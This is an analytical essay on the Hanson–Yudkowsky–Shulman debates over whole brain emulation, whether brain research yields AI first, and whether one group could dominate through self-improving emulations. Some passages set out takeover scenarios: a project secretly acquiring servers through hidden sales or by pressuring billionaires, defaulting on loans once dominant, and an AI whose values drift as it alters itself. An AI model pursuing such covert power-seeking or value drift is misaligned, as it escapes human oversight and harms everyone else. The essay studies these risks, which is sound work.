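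### Cities, tools and Cyc

Hanson's favourite comparison for a mind was a city. A planner could design a city with better roads and subway lines than New York's, but few people would move there if it were built in a desert. New York is valuable because of the people already in it and the many details they have got right. Hanson thought that a machine that began with an excellent architecture and almost no content would similarly remain far behind.

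The comparison leaves out how easily a computer can copy information. An AI could read what people have written, whereas a new city can't duplicate New York's residents. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky described an AI that understands text by itself and so absorbs a great deal of human knowledge from the Internet. He had written in 2008 that a small group of programmers acting as teachers, followed by a large supply of electronic data, would be enough for a well-designed mind.

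Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical architecture. Yudkowsky offered human babies as a possible counterexample. Hanson answered that babies inherit a lot of information about which patterns to look for, and that parents then direct their attention and tell them many things. Yudkowsky said this was close to how he imagined an AI, except that programmers would have to build in less at the start. By this point both accepted that an AI would need human knowledge, but they still disagreed about whether a few good principles would let it acquire most of that knowledge by itself.

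Hanson's historical example was Douglas Engelbart, a computer scientist who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better tools, then use those tools to build still better ones. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart understood much of what computers would become, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson doubted that even a look at modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because effective tools require thousands of small insights from many builders and users. The example suggests that a few correct ideas may be of little use without the details. But Yudkowsky was arguing about machines that could improve themselves, unlike Engelbart's tools.

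Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what to learn from the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. In the 1980s Lenat built Eurisko, which Yudkowsky thought might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had made. Lenat concluded that architecture was overrated and that AIs learned slowly because they had so little knowledge. He started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand until the system had enough to read and learn for itself. Hanson considered this a reasonable plan, but said Cyc had covered too small a fraction of common sense to give much reason to expect human-level AI soon.

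Yudkowsky thought that Cyc contained almost no real knowledge. He proposed a test in which programmers replace all the English names inside a system with random labels. He argued that Deep Blue, the chess program, would play as well as before, but Cyc would lose nearly everything because its statements mean something only to the people who read them. Hanson replied that the test would miss much of what people know, since a person would also be unable to hold a conversation if someone replaced every word they heard or spoke with a random one.

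Even if Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, its failure would show only that entering sentences by hand is a poor way to give a machine content. A mind might still need an enormous amount of content, as Hanson claimed. But his forecast depends on designers taking a very long time to build up what a copied brain already has, so he would also need a reason to think that no machine could gather content by learning.

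Yudkowsky's last argument was that the human mind has obvious flaws. Neurons are far slower than transistors, and scientists spend much of their effort on mistakes and distractions. He estimated that correcting such flaws could speed up the thinking behind scientific discovery at least a thousandfold. Hanson replied that he could tell when a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car. This objection seems right when the question is whether emulations or AI would come first. The brain's flaws suggest that a better mind is possible, but people who can see those flaws may still be unable to design one.

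### Views that crossed the divide

Despite their different forecasts, Hanson and FHI shared an interest in emulation. FHI published the Roadmap, and Sandberg went on studying the subject. In an FHI working paper, Sandberg (2014) described emulation as a hugely ambitious project, far beyond current capabilities and possibly not feasible even in theory, but he thought there were good reasons to expect dramatic consequences if it ever became feasible. According to Grace, he also tried to forecast its arrival with a statistical model. She also mentioned a more pessimistic outsider, the physicist Richard Jones, who argued that emulation was infeasible because it would require simulating individual molecules.

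Some online commenters also defended Hanson. One reader called emulation-first "a pretty crazy idea", but another, who was preparing a survey of the field, replied that it was not crazy at all. He compared emulation to the Moon landing as it looked in about 1962, when most of the remaining work was a matter of scale. However, he expected emulation to take much more than a decade, and he left it to experts to judge whether emulation or a sudden breakthrough in AI was more likely. Others expected work on emulation to give AI developers what they needed.

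Yudkowsky had nothing against emulation as a goal. In the comments on LessWrong, he told Hanson that if he came to think a sudden takeoff by AI was impossible, he would work on enhancing human intelligence, on uploading or on AI that improved more gradually. He wanted people to build an AI they understood well, but he wrote that by default the first powerful AI would come from researchers with shallow insights, and that its values might change as it altered itself, until they became fixed in a form nobody had chosen.

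## Whether brain research would yield AI before a full emulation

Around 2010, researchers at the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) and FHI mostly agreed that the world would probably be safer if emulations arrived before hand-built AI, but they were much less sure that anyone should pay to speed emulation up. Studying brains closely enough to copy one might show AI developers how to build a brain-inspired system first, and several of these researchers thought that would be worse than either alternative. Hanson's comparison of emulation to porting software suggests that the research needn't lead to brain-inspired AI first.

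### From neuroscience to brain-inspired AI

The argument against speeding up emulation has four steps:

- Emulating a brain requires a great deal of new neuroscience.
- That neuroscience will arrive piecemeal, and some of the pieces will show how brains learn and solve problems.
- AI developers can use those pieces without scanning a whole brain or copying anyone's memories.
- Extra money for emulation will therefore tend to produce brain-inspired AI before it produces an emulation.

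Hardly anyone disputes that emulation requires more neuroscience. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon called computational neuroscience the most likely bottleneck. She added that progress in it would also speed up brain-like AI, as would better hardware and brain imaging.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that researchers will be able to model some parts of a brain well before they can model the rest. Some brain regions are easier to reach than others, biologists understand some kinds of cell better than others, and a recording method that covers more tissue usually shows it less sharply. The post argues that a scanning method is very unlikely to yield no data until the equipment is finished and then capture an entire brain at once. It calls the earlier results partial brain emulations,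 a term that covers an accurate long-term model of a single neuron and the tools for making one.

Partial results are much less certain to reveal how a brain computes. Hanson's porting argument implies that good models of cells can leave the overall design unexplained. One reader of a Singularity Institute report argued similarly that AI developers with perfect models of neurons would be like someone who understands transistors and wants to build an AI from them. Another reader replied that evolution has already shaped neurons for building minds, whereas nobody designed transistors for that purpose. Developers would also have a working example of how to arrange the neurons, and could start with the simpler parts of the brain.

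The porting reply is weakest on learning. An em with a job has to form memories, so its builders need rules for how synapses change over hours and days as well as over milliseconds. AI developers would like to have the same rules. A team could leave them out, but the net-harmful post predicts that the resulting model would match the original for perhaps thirty seconds and not for ten minutes. The post suggests that an emulated person who lasted one minute would be about as useful as a modern language model.

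Knowing the rule for one synapse would still not be enough to design a mind, and how much it would help AI developers depends on how brains are organised. If the cortex runs much the same learning algorithm everywhere, developers could learn most of what they want to know from a small piece of tissue. If a mind consists of very many specialised parts, as Hanson believed, they would also need to know how the parts are arranged, and they might not learn that until the emulation was nearly finished. Hanson's view of intelligence therefore supports his forecast in two ways, since it implies both that AI is hard to design and that partial copies of a brain would be less useful to AI developers.

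One reader who replied to the post took the uniform view of the cortex and also doubted that anyone could copy a brain without understanding it. The reader said that even the fastest modern computer could not simulate the individual transistors of the 1972 arcade game Pong fast enough to keep up with the original. Emulators of old games avoid this problem by ignoring the transistors, and porting a brain likewise depends on scale separation, which would let modellers ignore the brain's finest details. If brains lack that separation, a copy made without understanding would need too much computing power to run, and emulation would have to wait for a theory of the brain that AI developers could also use.

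So far, AI developers have taken little from neuroscience. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo posted online in 2026, tries to classify the main innovations in deep learning by how much each owed to the study of brains. It puts the share that came from neuroscience at about 20% on a generous count of the whole history, roughly 5% over the past fifteen years, and close to zero over the past five. Even convolutional networks, which people often cite as the best example, relied from the start on distant parts of the network sharing exactly the same connection strengths, which doesn't happen in brains.

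The net-harmful post agrees that few ideas have passed from brain science to AI, but attributes this to neuroscience not having got very far yet. Past experience would then tell us little about a project that came close to a real emulation. That may be right, but it leaves the argument in a position where the best available evidence can't count against it. The post also cites Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding that hopes to discover the brain's core algorithm. The funding shows that some investors expect partial results to be valuable, but not that those investors are right.

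Work on small animals could show which side is right. Suppose a team models a fly's brain cell by cell, and the model correctly predicts the fly's behavior in situations the team didn't use to build it. If nobody could yet explain how the fly learns well enough to use the method in other software, copying would have come before understanding, as Hanson expects. If AI developers instead improved their own systems with a learning rule from the half-finished model, the worry about partial results would look justified.

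In practice, emulation and brain-inspired AI may be hard to tell apart, because modellers can fill gaps in their data with machine learning. They adjust the unknown settings until the model behaves like the animal or performs a task well. Two prominent recent models of the fruit fly's brain used methods of this kind. The net-harmful post objects that finding settings that work is much easier than finding those of the original brain, so the model becomes more capable without becoming much more like the animal. A team that began by copying a human brain could end up with brain-inspired AI this way, even if nobody outside the team ever saw its results.

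### The Singularity Institute's changing advice

The early discussions were mostly favourable to emulation. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon (2011) reported an informal poll of people at a workshop of the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference her institute organised. The vast majority thought emulation would be a safer way to enter the age of human-level AI. She gave no exact numbers, and the attendees were not a random sample. The question was also about which route was safer, not whether to fund emulation.

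Salamon gave three reasons to agree with them. Psychologists already know a good deal about people, so institutions could choose suitable candidates for scanning and design their incentives in advance. Emulations could run fast and in many copies, which would help them monitor the less human AIs that came later. They could also do more thinking per unit of computing power available to them. To an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, a three-month computation would seem to take about 250 years, so Salamon expected emulated researchers to rely more on deep theory and less on brute force.

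In the talk that drew on Shulman's work, she argued that a world with emulations could not last, because if human researchers can design AI, emulated researchers can design it faster. She listed four outcomes that might last: totalitarian rule, human extinction, a controlled intelligence explosion (in which machines rapidly improve themselves) and an uncontrolled one. She therefore asked whether a period of emulation would improve the chances of the good outcomes, and thought it probably would.

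One of her examples was a race between two countries. The United States built a nuclear bomb about four years before any other country. If a country with a similar lead had emulations running 1,000 times faster than people, they would have 4,000 subjective years to work on safety before their rivals caught up. The calculation assumes that the leader has plenty of computers and chooses to spend the time on safety. If several groups had emulations at once, each would also have more time to build a dangerous AI.

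Salamon was least certain whether anyone could make emulation come first. Hardware was hard to influence because so much money already went into it, but funders might pay for automated imaging or more computational neuroscience. She did not know whether such spending would help emulation more than brain-like AI. She also mentioned that a partly controlled AI might be able to create the emulations, who could then design a more advanced AI. In that case, a limited form of AI would come before emulation, reversing Hanson's order.

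After the 2011 summit, the institute held a two-day workshop that used participants' estimates to try to reach a recommendation. The participants gave humanity roughly a 14% chance of a "win" if hand-built AI came first, and thought brain-inspired AI was likely to arrive before emulation. Timing was the most important consideration in the end. They judged that accelerating emulation technology would, if anything, bring superintelligent machines sooner, and that an earlier arrival would make a win less likely, other things being equal. Their collective best guess was that humanity should not accelerate emulation.

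The institute acknowledged in its report on the workshop that the exercise had many design shortcomings, and that the answer reflected only the considerations evaluated so far. The 14% figure is also hard to interpret. One reader, who thought the chance was much lower, wondered whether the group had counted partial successes as wins. The report called timing a "tiebreaker", which suggests that the participants found the other considerations closely balanced, so a modest change in their view of brain-inspired AI could have changed the advice.

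The argument from timing applies equally to hand-built AI. When a reader pointed this out, one of the people behind the report agreed and said the institute had already recommended against speeding up hand-built AI too. According to a colleague's summary, Yudkowsky thought accurate copies of particular people would give humanity better odds than whatever other AI might come first. But he also thought a push for the necessary brain science would probably produce brain-inspired AI or crude emulations, and would leave less time for work on safety.

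### One transition or two

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns of a second transition, from emulations to hand-built AI. Hand-built AI isn't bound by the limits of the human brain, as emulations are, so it should eventually become more powerful whichever arrives first. If AI comes first and goes well, people may still develop emulations later, but they would then have a powerful AI to help manage the risk.

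Whether emulation-first is safer overall depends on how much it reduces the danger of the later transition to AI. If, for example, emulation carries a 10% chance of catastrophe and AI built afterwards by emulations carries 30%, the total risk is 37% (1 − 0.9 × 0.7). Emulation-first would then be safer only if going straight to AI carried a risk above 37%.

Each entry in the table is the risk from later AI at which the two orders are equally dangerous. Developing emulation first reduces the total risk only if the risk from later AI is below that level. The entry is calculated by dividing the chance of surviving AI if it comes first by the chance of surviving emulation, then subtracting the result from 1.

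| Risk if AI comes first | Break-even risk from later AI, if emulation carries 10% | Break-even risk from later AI, if emulation carries 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | Impossible |
| 40% | 33% | 20% |
| 60% | 56% | 47% |
| 80% | 78% | 73% |

If someone puts the risk from AI at 20%, a 10% risk from emulation is worth taking only if emulations would cut the AI risk almost in half. If they put the AI risk at 80%, emulations need only cut it to 78%. Pessimists about AI therefore have much more reason to want emulation first. Bostrom similarly concluded, without using these numbers, that developing emulations first is attractive only to somebody quite pessimistic about biological humans' ability to manage AI.

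Eth accepted that the later transition would probably be more dangerous, but thought that emulations would make it considerably safer. He began by arguing that the first emulation probably wouldn't take over the world, since billions of beings with human-level intelligence already exist and none of them has done so. Psychologists and psychiatrists would know some of the signs of an antisocial emulation, whereas nobody has comparable experience with hand-built AI. The brain's messy design would also slow an emulation's attempts to improve itself, giving people more time to stop a dangerous one.

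Some of Eth's reasons for expecting safer AI afterwards come from *The Age of Em*. Hanson expects emulations to be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people today, and, on weaker evidence, better at coordinating and preparing for disasters. Eth also suggested that an AI could learn human values from people's feedback on its behaviour, and that fast emulations could give far more feedback in the same time. He argued that if a team of such able emulations couldn't build a safe AI, ordinary humans would be even less likely to do so.

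He noticed an argument for the other side in the same book. An em economy would be much more competitive than ours, and companies in a tight race might treat safety as optional. They would also copy people for profit, so the ems in charge of AI research might be less ethical than the people a careful committee would choose. Eth did not think anyone could say whether this economy would have time to form before AI arrived.

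Participants in the Singularity Institute's online discussions argued that faster researchers would speed up work on both safe and unsafe AI, so emulation might only make the same race happen sooner. Anyone who controlled most of the emulations could deliberately hold AI back, but gaining that control would be hard. Another participant thought even an open race among emulations would be an improvement, because the careful side might need only a small lead rather than the large one it needs now. That seems optimistic if making AI safe takes much more work than making it powerful, since emulation does not change the amount of extra work.

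A second transition also affects the arithmetic of technology coupling. Suppose again that emulation-first carries a total risk of 37%, and that hand-built AI carries 50% if it comes first and brain-inspired AI 70%. Each percentage point of probability moved from hand-built AI to emulation then avoids 0.13 points of risk, and each point moved to brain-inspired AI adds 0.20. A research programme that raised emulation's chance of coming first by five points would reduce risk by 0.65 points, but it would do more harm than good if it also raised brain-inspired AI's chance of coming first by more than 3.25 points. Funders would need to predict differences this small between two technologies that don't exist yet.

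### Paying for emulation as a safety measure

The early online case for funding emulation presented it as a hedge in case making AI safe proved too difficult. Its author compared two worlds. In one, people build an AI that their best scientists believe is friendly, test it as well as they can and connect it to the Internet. In the other, they upload 1,000 of their best engineers, scientists, philosophers and business people. The author argued that if a few uploads turned out to be sociopaths, the others could restrain them, but that nobody might be able to restrain a single AI that turned out badly. The author also thought the public would more easily understand the danger of uploading a sociopath than that of a badly designed AI.

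Critics replied that power corrupts people too, and that uploads willing to change themselves to multiply faster would gradually replace those that were not. A researcher who worked with the Singularity Institute agreed that emulation would probably be the better technology to have first, but doubted that speeding it up was the best use of money. People might be able to create institutions for emulations fairly quickly, whereas the theory needed for safe AI might take decades regardless of funding. If AI was also likely to arrive with less warning, it needed more attention from the few people who planned so far ahead. The researcher added that the science behind emulation might lead to powerful AI well before it led to an emulation, as Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had suggested.

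Some people looked for parts of the work that would help emulation without helping AI. One proposal was to develop imaging so quickly that detailed scans were ready before anyone had good models of neurons. Developers would then have little reason to settle for crude emulations or designs loosely based on the brain. Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg, who examined the dangers of emulation in 2013, tentatively suggested that scanning brains before fully understanding them might also be safer, because more people would be among the first emulations. They were more confident that emulation would be safer if it came early, while computers were still slow and its effects would be gradual.

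A sceptic replied that better imaging would be available to everyone, including teams that cared little about safety. A team that insisted on an accurate copy would still have more to do than one that accepted anything useful, so it would need a very large lead and the patience not to use it up. The objection is serious, but it applies mainly to projects that are already close to success. The proposal would do some good if scans helped accurate emulation more than they helped rival approaches, which is plausible because a brain-inspired AI doesn't need the wiring of any particular person.

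Eth's candidate was the nanoscale neural probe, a device small enough to record activity inside living cells. He argued that the brain processes much of its information at that scale, so emulation was unlikely to succeed without observing many synapses at work in a living brain. Designers of brain-inspired AI need less detail and could perhaps do without the probes. Eth acknowledged that the probes would help neuroscience in general, including the study of how neural circuits function. His proposal therefore works only if the lack of these details delays emulation much more than it delays brain-inspired AI, and he gave no measurements to show this.

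The idea of a push for emulation revived when many people began to expect AI much sooner. Sandberg co-hosted the Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) outside Oxford. Foresight, a non-profit that promotes ambitious technologies, presented emulation as software intelligence that would share human values because it came directly from human brains. Foresight wrote in the meeting's report that, as far as it knew, nobody had comprehensively evaluated the subject since the 2008 Roadmap. People had worried before that the neuroscience needed for emulation might help AI developers without helping safety, but they had never reached a consensus.

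According to Foresight Institute's *Foresight Neurotech Workshop 2023* (2023), speeding up emulation is a viable strategy only if AI is not extremely close, a concerted effort could make a large difference, and that effort would not create other risks or ethical problems. At the Oxford meeting, a researcher known as davidad presented a plan for a crash programme. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* records a later discussion of the plan, whose participants included Sandberg and MIRI's Lisa Thiergart. The organiser thought the plan would be hugely important if it worked, but found that few people knew about it.

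The net-harmful post makes the strongest claims against such programmes. It argues that a true emulation would help humanity a great deal, but that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problems on the way would do harm. A project could in theory avoid this harm by staying secret until it finished, but the post argues that a project of the necessary size probably could not keep its secrets. It also argues that copying everything without trying to understand it would not avoid the harm, because a team that learned to copy a whole brain would first have learned to copy a piece of cortex, which others could train to do useful work.

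The reader who raised the example of Pong agreed that projects aiming at a full emulation were probably harmful, but wanted an exception for connectomes, the wiring maps of brains. Thousands of small studies already examine the circuits of the cortex, so a map of a whole brain would add little to what they reveal about how the cortex learns. It would add much more to the study of innate drives such as loneliness and compassion. The reader said that those drives depend on a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and that researchers describe about ten groups a year. At that rate, describing 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A map could show which groups to study first, and so help people design AIs that care about others.

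The post's author was not much reassured, and replied that many people had justified risky AI research by its benefits for safety, with bad results, and that the organisations that funded them had failed to see which projects would do harm. The reader answered that this was a reason to examine each new proposal sceptically, but not to reject them all. The two disagreed less about connectomes than the post's title suggests, since its author did not claim that a project limited to mapping would be dangerous. They disagreed mainly about how much risk of faster AI to accept in return for knowledge that might make AI safer.

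The 2026 memo contains a rough estimate of that risk. Suppose somebody spends $100 million on emulation before human-level AI exists. The memo puts relevant neuroscience spending at $1 billion to $2 billion a year, so the $100 million would buy about 7% of a year's research. If neuroscience accounts for 3% of progress in AI, the spending would bring AI forward by 0.07 × 0.03 = 0.21% of a year, or about 0.8 of a day.

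| Estimate | Neuroscience's share of AI progress | $100 million as a share of a year's relevant neuroscience | Time by which AI arrives sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 5% | 0.2 days |
| Central | 3% | 7% | 0.8 days |
| High | 10% | 10% | 4 days |

The high estimate allows for a major discovery by assuming a 20% chance per decade of an insight that advances AI by five years. That averages one extra year of progress per decade, or 10%. The AI model Claude mostly wrote the appendix these numbers come from, and the memo's author says it is less polished than the main text. The calculation also treats emulation research as no more useful to AI developers than other neuroscience, but even if it were ten times as useful, the central estimate would be only about eight days. These estimates don't apply to a much larger programme that came close to success, which is the kind the net-harmful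 post mainly discusses.

The memo's author expects AI to arrive before emulation, so the benefits of the same $100 million are small too. The money would shorten the later wait for emulations by about 0.3 months, or nine days. Those days would matter only if governments had agreed to halt AI development while people built emulations, and the agreement would otherwise have collapsed just before the emulations were ready. The author estimates a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety at all, a 10% chance of such a halt if they would be, and a 0.3% chance that the timing would make the difference.

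If success would reduce the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, the expected reduction is 0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or three in a million. The author calls the calculation very stylised, and several of its inputs are little more than guesses. Anyone who thinks emulation could still arrive before AI would reject the calculation's starting point, and would have to weigh a larger possible benefit against the greater danger posed by what AI developers might learn from the research.

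## Whether emulations would compete or one group would dominate

Hanson expected that if emulations came first, rival companies would be selling them within a few years of the first success, so the change would be fast but widely shared. Carl Shulman thought the first group with cheap emulations might instead use them to design cheaper ones, and so gain a lead large enough to take control of the world. They argued about this in November 2008, in blog posts and comments that MIRI later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson's scenario and most of the exchange left out other kinds of machine intelligence.

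### From the first em to a market

In *Emulations Go Foom* ("foom" was the debaters' word for a sudden burst of self-improvement), Hanson began with what investors could gain. An em has little direct value if running it costs more than hiring a person with the same skills. But he thought exclusive rights to an em that cost less than most human wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. A 1% chance of winning even $1 trillion is worth $10 billion on average. Hanson doubted that anyone who controlled a trillion dollars would believe in a project with such odds, but he expected dozens of groups to try once an attempt cost less than a billion.

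Most of these projects would fail within a decade, and their failures would show others what not to try. Eventually one would produce an em that was clearly sane and cooperative, and the news would bring rival projects enormous investment. Hanson couldn't imagine many ways to emulate a brain, so he thought rivals could adopt the successful method without starting again. He therefore estimated that the leader could hardly be much more than a year ahead.

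The leader would then try to make its em cheaper to run. It would start selling once ems cost much less than the wages in some profession with members available to scan. Sales might make its secrets more likely to leak, but the revenue would be too tempting to refuse. Regulators, customers and employers could take months or years to adapt, which would give rivals time to catch up. The first group to make an em might not be the first to sell one, or the first to make them very cheap.

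Hanson expected an unequal outcome. The leading company's shareholders might gain trillions, and one country might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution. But he doubted that anyone could get far enough ahead to rule everyone else. Humans left chimpanzees far behind because chimpanzees couldn't copy human innovations. Farming and industry spread partly by imitation, so the first farmers and industrialists gained much smaller leads. He expected knowledge about emulations to leak in the same way.

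A one-year lead could still matter a great deal. If an economy doubles every month, as in *The Age of Em*, a group that stays a year ahead is about 4,000 times as rich as the group behind it. The first project couldn't grow that fast until it had cheap ems and factories to go with them. Hanson's argument therefore depends on the leaks happening before growth speeds up.

### Which technology arrives last

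How suddenly ems would affect the economy depends on which arrives last: scanning, cell models or computing power.

The economist James Miller, in a guest post for the debate, described what might happen if computing power is the limiting factor. In his scenario, a group with $300 million rents computers at off-peak times instead of buying them. If a thousand hours of computing is enough to prove that the em works, the money might pay for the use of about $3 billion worth of hardware. Even then, the em might run at only a tenth of human speed.

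Such an em couldn't compete with human workers, because running it at human speed would take $30 billion worth of hardware. Suppose an em becomes competitive when its hardware costs $300,000, and computer prices halve every two years. Prices would have to fall by a factor of 100,000, which would take 33 years. If better software cut the computing requirement by a factor of 1,000, in line with the savings Hanson expected, it would take about 13 years. In both cases the world would have a long warning, and many groups could prepare.

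The warning didn't reassure Miller, who expected governments to spend trillions of dollars on their own projects once they saw that cheap ems were coming. The United States and China might both prefer to go slowly, but each would take large risks for fear that the other would win. Hanson replied that there need not be a "race" to "win".

If the cell models arrive last, computers will keep getting cheaper in the meantime. Suppose the hardware for one em costs $1 million, but nobody has the models for another 20 years. If the price halves every two years, it will fall to about $1,000, and a company with $1 billion worth of computers could run a million ems as soon as the first one worked. This would be a hardware overhang, which AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines for AI as a situation where enough computers to run many powerful systems already exist by the time somebody develops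 the software, so many systems probably follow the first almost at once.

If scanning were the last technology to arrive, the overhang would be the same, but there would probably be more warning, because automated scanning plants are large and take time to build. If cell models came last, one laboratory might, with little warning, discover a missing fact about how synapses change. Late cell models would therefore best suit a group that hopes to take everyone else by surprise.

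In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg (2010) summarised a talk he and Shulman had given about the same problem in AI. If good software is easy to write, the first human-level AI will run on the largest computers its builders can afford, leaving little capacity for copies, and further growth will have to wait for more hardware. If good software is hard to write, it will arrive late, when computers are plentiful, and the change will be abrupt. Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth transition. He added that there could be a similar surplus of hardware for emulations if slow progress in neuroscience delayed them.

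This is awkward for Hanson, who thought ems might take a century to arrive but expected and wanted many groups to share the gains. His forecast avoids the problem only if computing power is the last required technology to arrive, which could happen if emulation needs a lot of biological detail. On the slower of the Roadmap's two trends, a million dollars would not buy enough computing for a level 6 model until 2087.

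Sandberg suggested speeding up scanning and neuroscience so that computing hardware would be the last requirement to be met. He thought it would be relatively good even if this research led to AI first, because AI would also arrive while hardware was scarce. A year later, the Singularity Institute's workshop gave the opposite advice, mainly to gain time.

### Ems that design cheaper ems

Shulman's reply, *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, starts when Hanson's leading project is ready to sell. A few thousand engineers have got it that far and are still making progress. Running its ems now costs less than hiring skilled people, so the project can scan its own engineers and run copies of them. A copy can run at high speed while it learns a new subject, then be copied many times with that knowledge. The number of computers now limits how much research the project can do, rather than the number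 of experts.

A government-backed project could take over a large share of the country's server farms and run many millions of copies of its emulations. Shulman thought a government would seize any private project it found out about. A firm that escaped notice could pay for computers by selling music, books and games that its emulations had made, without saying who made them. It could also secretly use promises or threats to win over a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who controlled large numbers of servers.

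He described the feedback with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years already spent on improving em design. The hardware, h, is the amount of computing the project has, which he treated as fixed in the short run. The efficiency, e, is the number of em researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it depends on s. The project has h × e researchers at work, so its knowledge grows at the rate:

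ds/dt = h × e(s)

Shulman wrote that growth with a steady doubling would need a very specific function e(s), and a different one for each value of h. Self-improvement would become very slow with much less hardware, and would become an "immediate explosion" with ten times as much.

A simple family of functions, e = k × s^a, can test this. Efficiency is e, the project's knowledge is s, k sets the initial efficiency, and a measures how strongly efficiency responds to research. Quadrupling a project's knowledge doubles its ems' efficiency if a is 0.5, quadruples it if a is 1, and multiplies it by eight if a is 1.5.

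In the table, k is set so that the project's knowledge would double in the first year if research stayed at its initial pace. The last two columns give the time until each unit of hardware can run 100 times as many researchers as at the start.

| a | How efficiency grows | Original hardware | Ten times the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | By the same amount each year | 198 years | 20 years |
| 1 | Doubles every 8.3 months | 4.6 years | 5.5 months |
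| 1.5 | Faster and faster, becoming infinite after 2 years | 1.6 years | 8 weeks |

The second column describes growth on the original hardware. With ten times as much hardware, the doubling time for a = 1 falls to 25 days, and efficiency for a = 1.5 becomes infinite after ten weeks. Real efficiency can't become infinite, so the model must fail before then, for example because the ems approach a physical limit.

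In every row, ten times the hardware makes everything happen in a tenth of the time. This follows from the equation for any function e(s), because multiplying h by ten has the same effect as running the clock ten times as fast. Steady doubling requires a function with a = 1, but the same function works for every value of h. Shulman's statement that each h needs its own function is correct only if the doubling time has to stay the same as h changes.

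More hardware therefore makes the explosion come sooner if a is above 1, but it can't turn steady growth into an explosion if a is below 1.

However, Shulman's practical conclusion doesn't depend on a true explosion, because a large enough jump in the workforce would transform em design quickly even with weak feedback. Suppose a project goes from a thousand human engineers to ten million ems of equal ability. If that speeds up research 10,000-fold, the 198 years in the first row shrink to about a week.

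That calculation assumes ten thousand times as many researchers do ten thousand times as much useful work. But according to Sandberg's summary of the 2010 talk, 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten, because some steps have to wait for the results of others. Ems could partly avoid this delay by running faster instead of in greater numbers. They could also test most changes to em software inside a computer, without waiting for slow physical experiments. Building new kinds of chips would still take factories and time.

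The value of a also affects whether a lead lasts. Suppose two projects both have the larger amount of hardware, but one started six months earlier. If a is 0.5, the leader's ems are 3.5 times as efficient as the rival's when the rival starts, but only 1.1 times as efficient five years later. If a is 1, they stay 148 times as efficient. If a is 1.5, the model breaks down for the leader before the rival starts.

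Nobody could measure the returns to em software research in 2008, and that is still true. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that forecasts of explosive self-improvement in AI rest on growth assumptions with too little support. Shulman's model has the same weakness, since he gave no evidence that returns to em research would be high enough to keep the leader far ahead.

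### Wholesale ems and insecure property

Hanson didn't discuss the form of e(s). He told Shulman that the argument was "a basic economic confusion". He argued that selling a product for more than it costs makes a firm rich, but anyone else with money can pay for research too, so being good at making ems gives a firm no special advantage at making them cheaper.

Yudkowsky answered that emulations would do the research, so whoever had the cheapest emulations would get the cheapest research. He argued that the leader would get its emulations "wholesale instead of retail", and that its advantage would compound.

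Hanson replied that a firm that uses its own product gives up what others would have paid for it, which economists call the opportunity cost. Suppose an em engineer costs $10 an hour to run and a rival would pay $90 an hour to hire it. If the leader uses that em in its own laboratory, it gives up $90 an hour, so its research is no cheaper than the rival's. Hanson added that if buying from oneself at cost were a big advantage, firms would join large cooperatives to do it. In practice, conglomerates are usually less efficient than the separate firms they could be broken into.

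This is a good answer if the leader has a fixed number of computers and is willing to rent out its ems. But if it can hire another computer for $10 an hour, it can rent one engineer to the rival and run a second for itself at a cost of only that $10. The cost would rise if the project's demand pushed up the price of computers. Even then, a rival without the design couldn't use the computers to run engineers of its own.

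Shulman argued that the leader would also have a reason not to sell its technology. While it alone knew how to make cost-effective ems, it would get a far higher return on research than anyone else. Once the technology was on the market, others might copy it, and competition would drive down profits. A firm interested only in money might therefore keep its ems in-house for a while and improve them. Yudkowsky pointed out that many software companies already keep their source code private and sell services instead. In the comments reprinted in MIRI's collection of the debate, Hanson didn't answer this point. He complained that each of his replies drew a much longer one, and he challenged Shulman to write a concise summary of the key argument.

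Miller defended part of Hanson's position with an example in which firm A has cheap ems and firm B needs a lot of time and money to catch up. If investors expect B to be profitable in the long run, B can raise all the money it wants, so A's higher earnings give it no financial advantage. Shulman accepted this only if lenders could rely on the law to enforce contracts, and if a firm could ask for money without a government finding out and seizing its technology. A firm that planned to use a loan for its own intelligence explosion could promise extremely high interest, but if the explosion succeeded, no court could make the firm pay.

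Miller's point rules out a leader's advantage in raising money, but not in time. Firm B could offer very high salaries and still find only a limited number of human experts, while firm A could copy the ones it had. Shulman's original argument was about this shortage of experts, and appeals to opportunity cost and capital markets don't fully answer it.

Hanson and Shulman also disagreed about secrecy. Shulman noted that companies and armies often keep secrets for months or years. The Manhattan Project's atomic bomb secrets leaked to the Soviet Union, but he blamed this on scientists who sympathised with communism. He said that security against Nazi Germany had worked better. A project staffed by copies of a few loyal people might leak less. Hanson replied that he had never claimed secrets always get out, only that human projects leak much more to one another than humans leaked to chimpanzees.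 The comparison is true but too loose to show whether a project could hide its methods for the six months or a year that might matter.

The longest argument was about governments. Shulman thought it absurd that an American or Chinese president who understood ems would leave them in private hands, since ems would push wages below what humans need to live on and upset the military balance. Hanson thought ems were like other inventions that reduce costs, and unlike nuclear weapons, which are useful only for war. He said Shulman's comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants" and warned that people who assume everyone else is preparing for total war will bring one about. Shulman answered that he didn't think peace was impossible. He wanted treaties backed by inspection, so that no country would have to trust the leader's motives.

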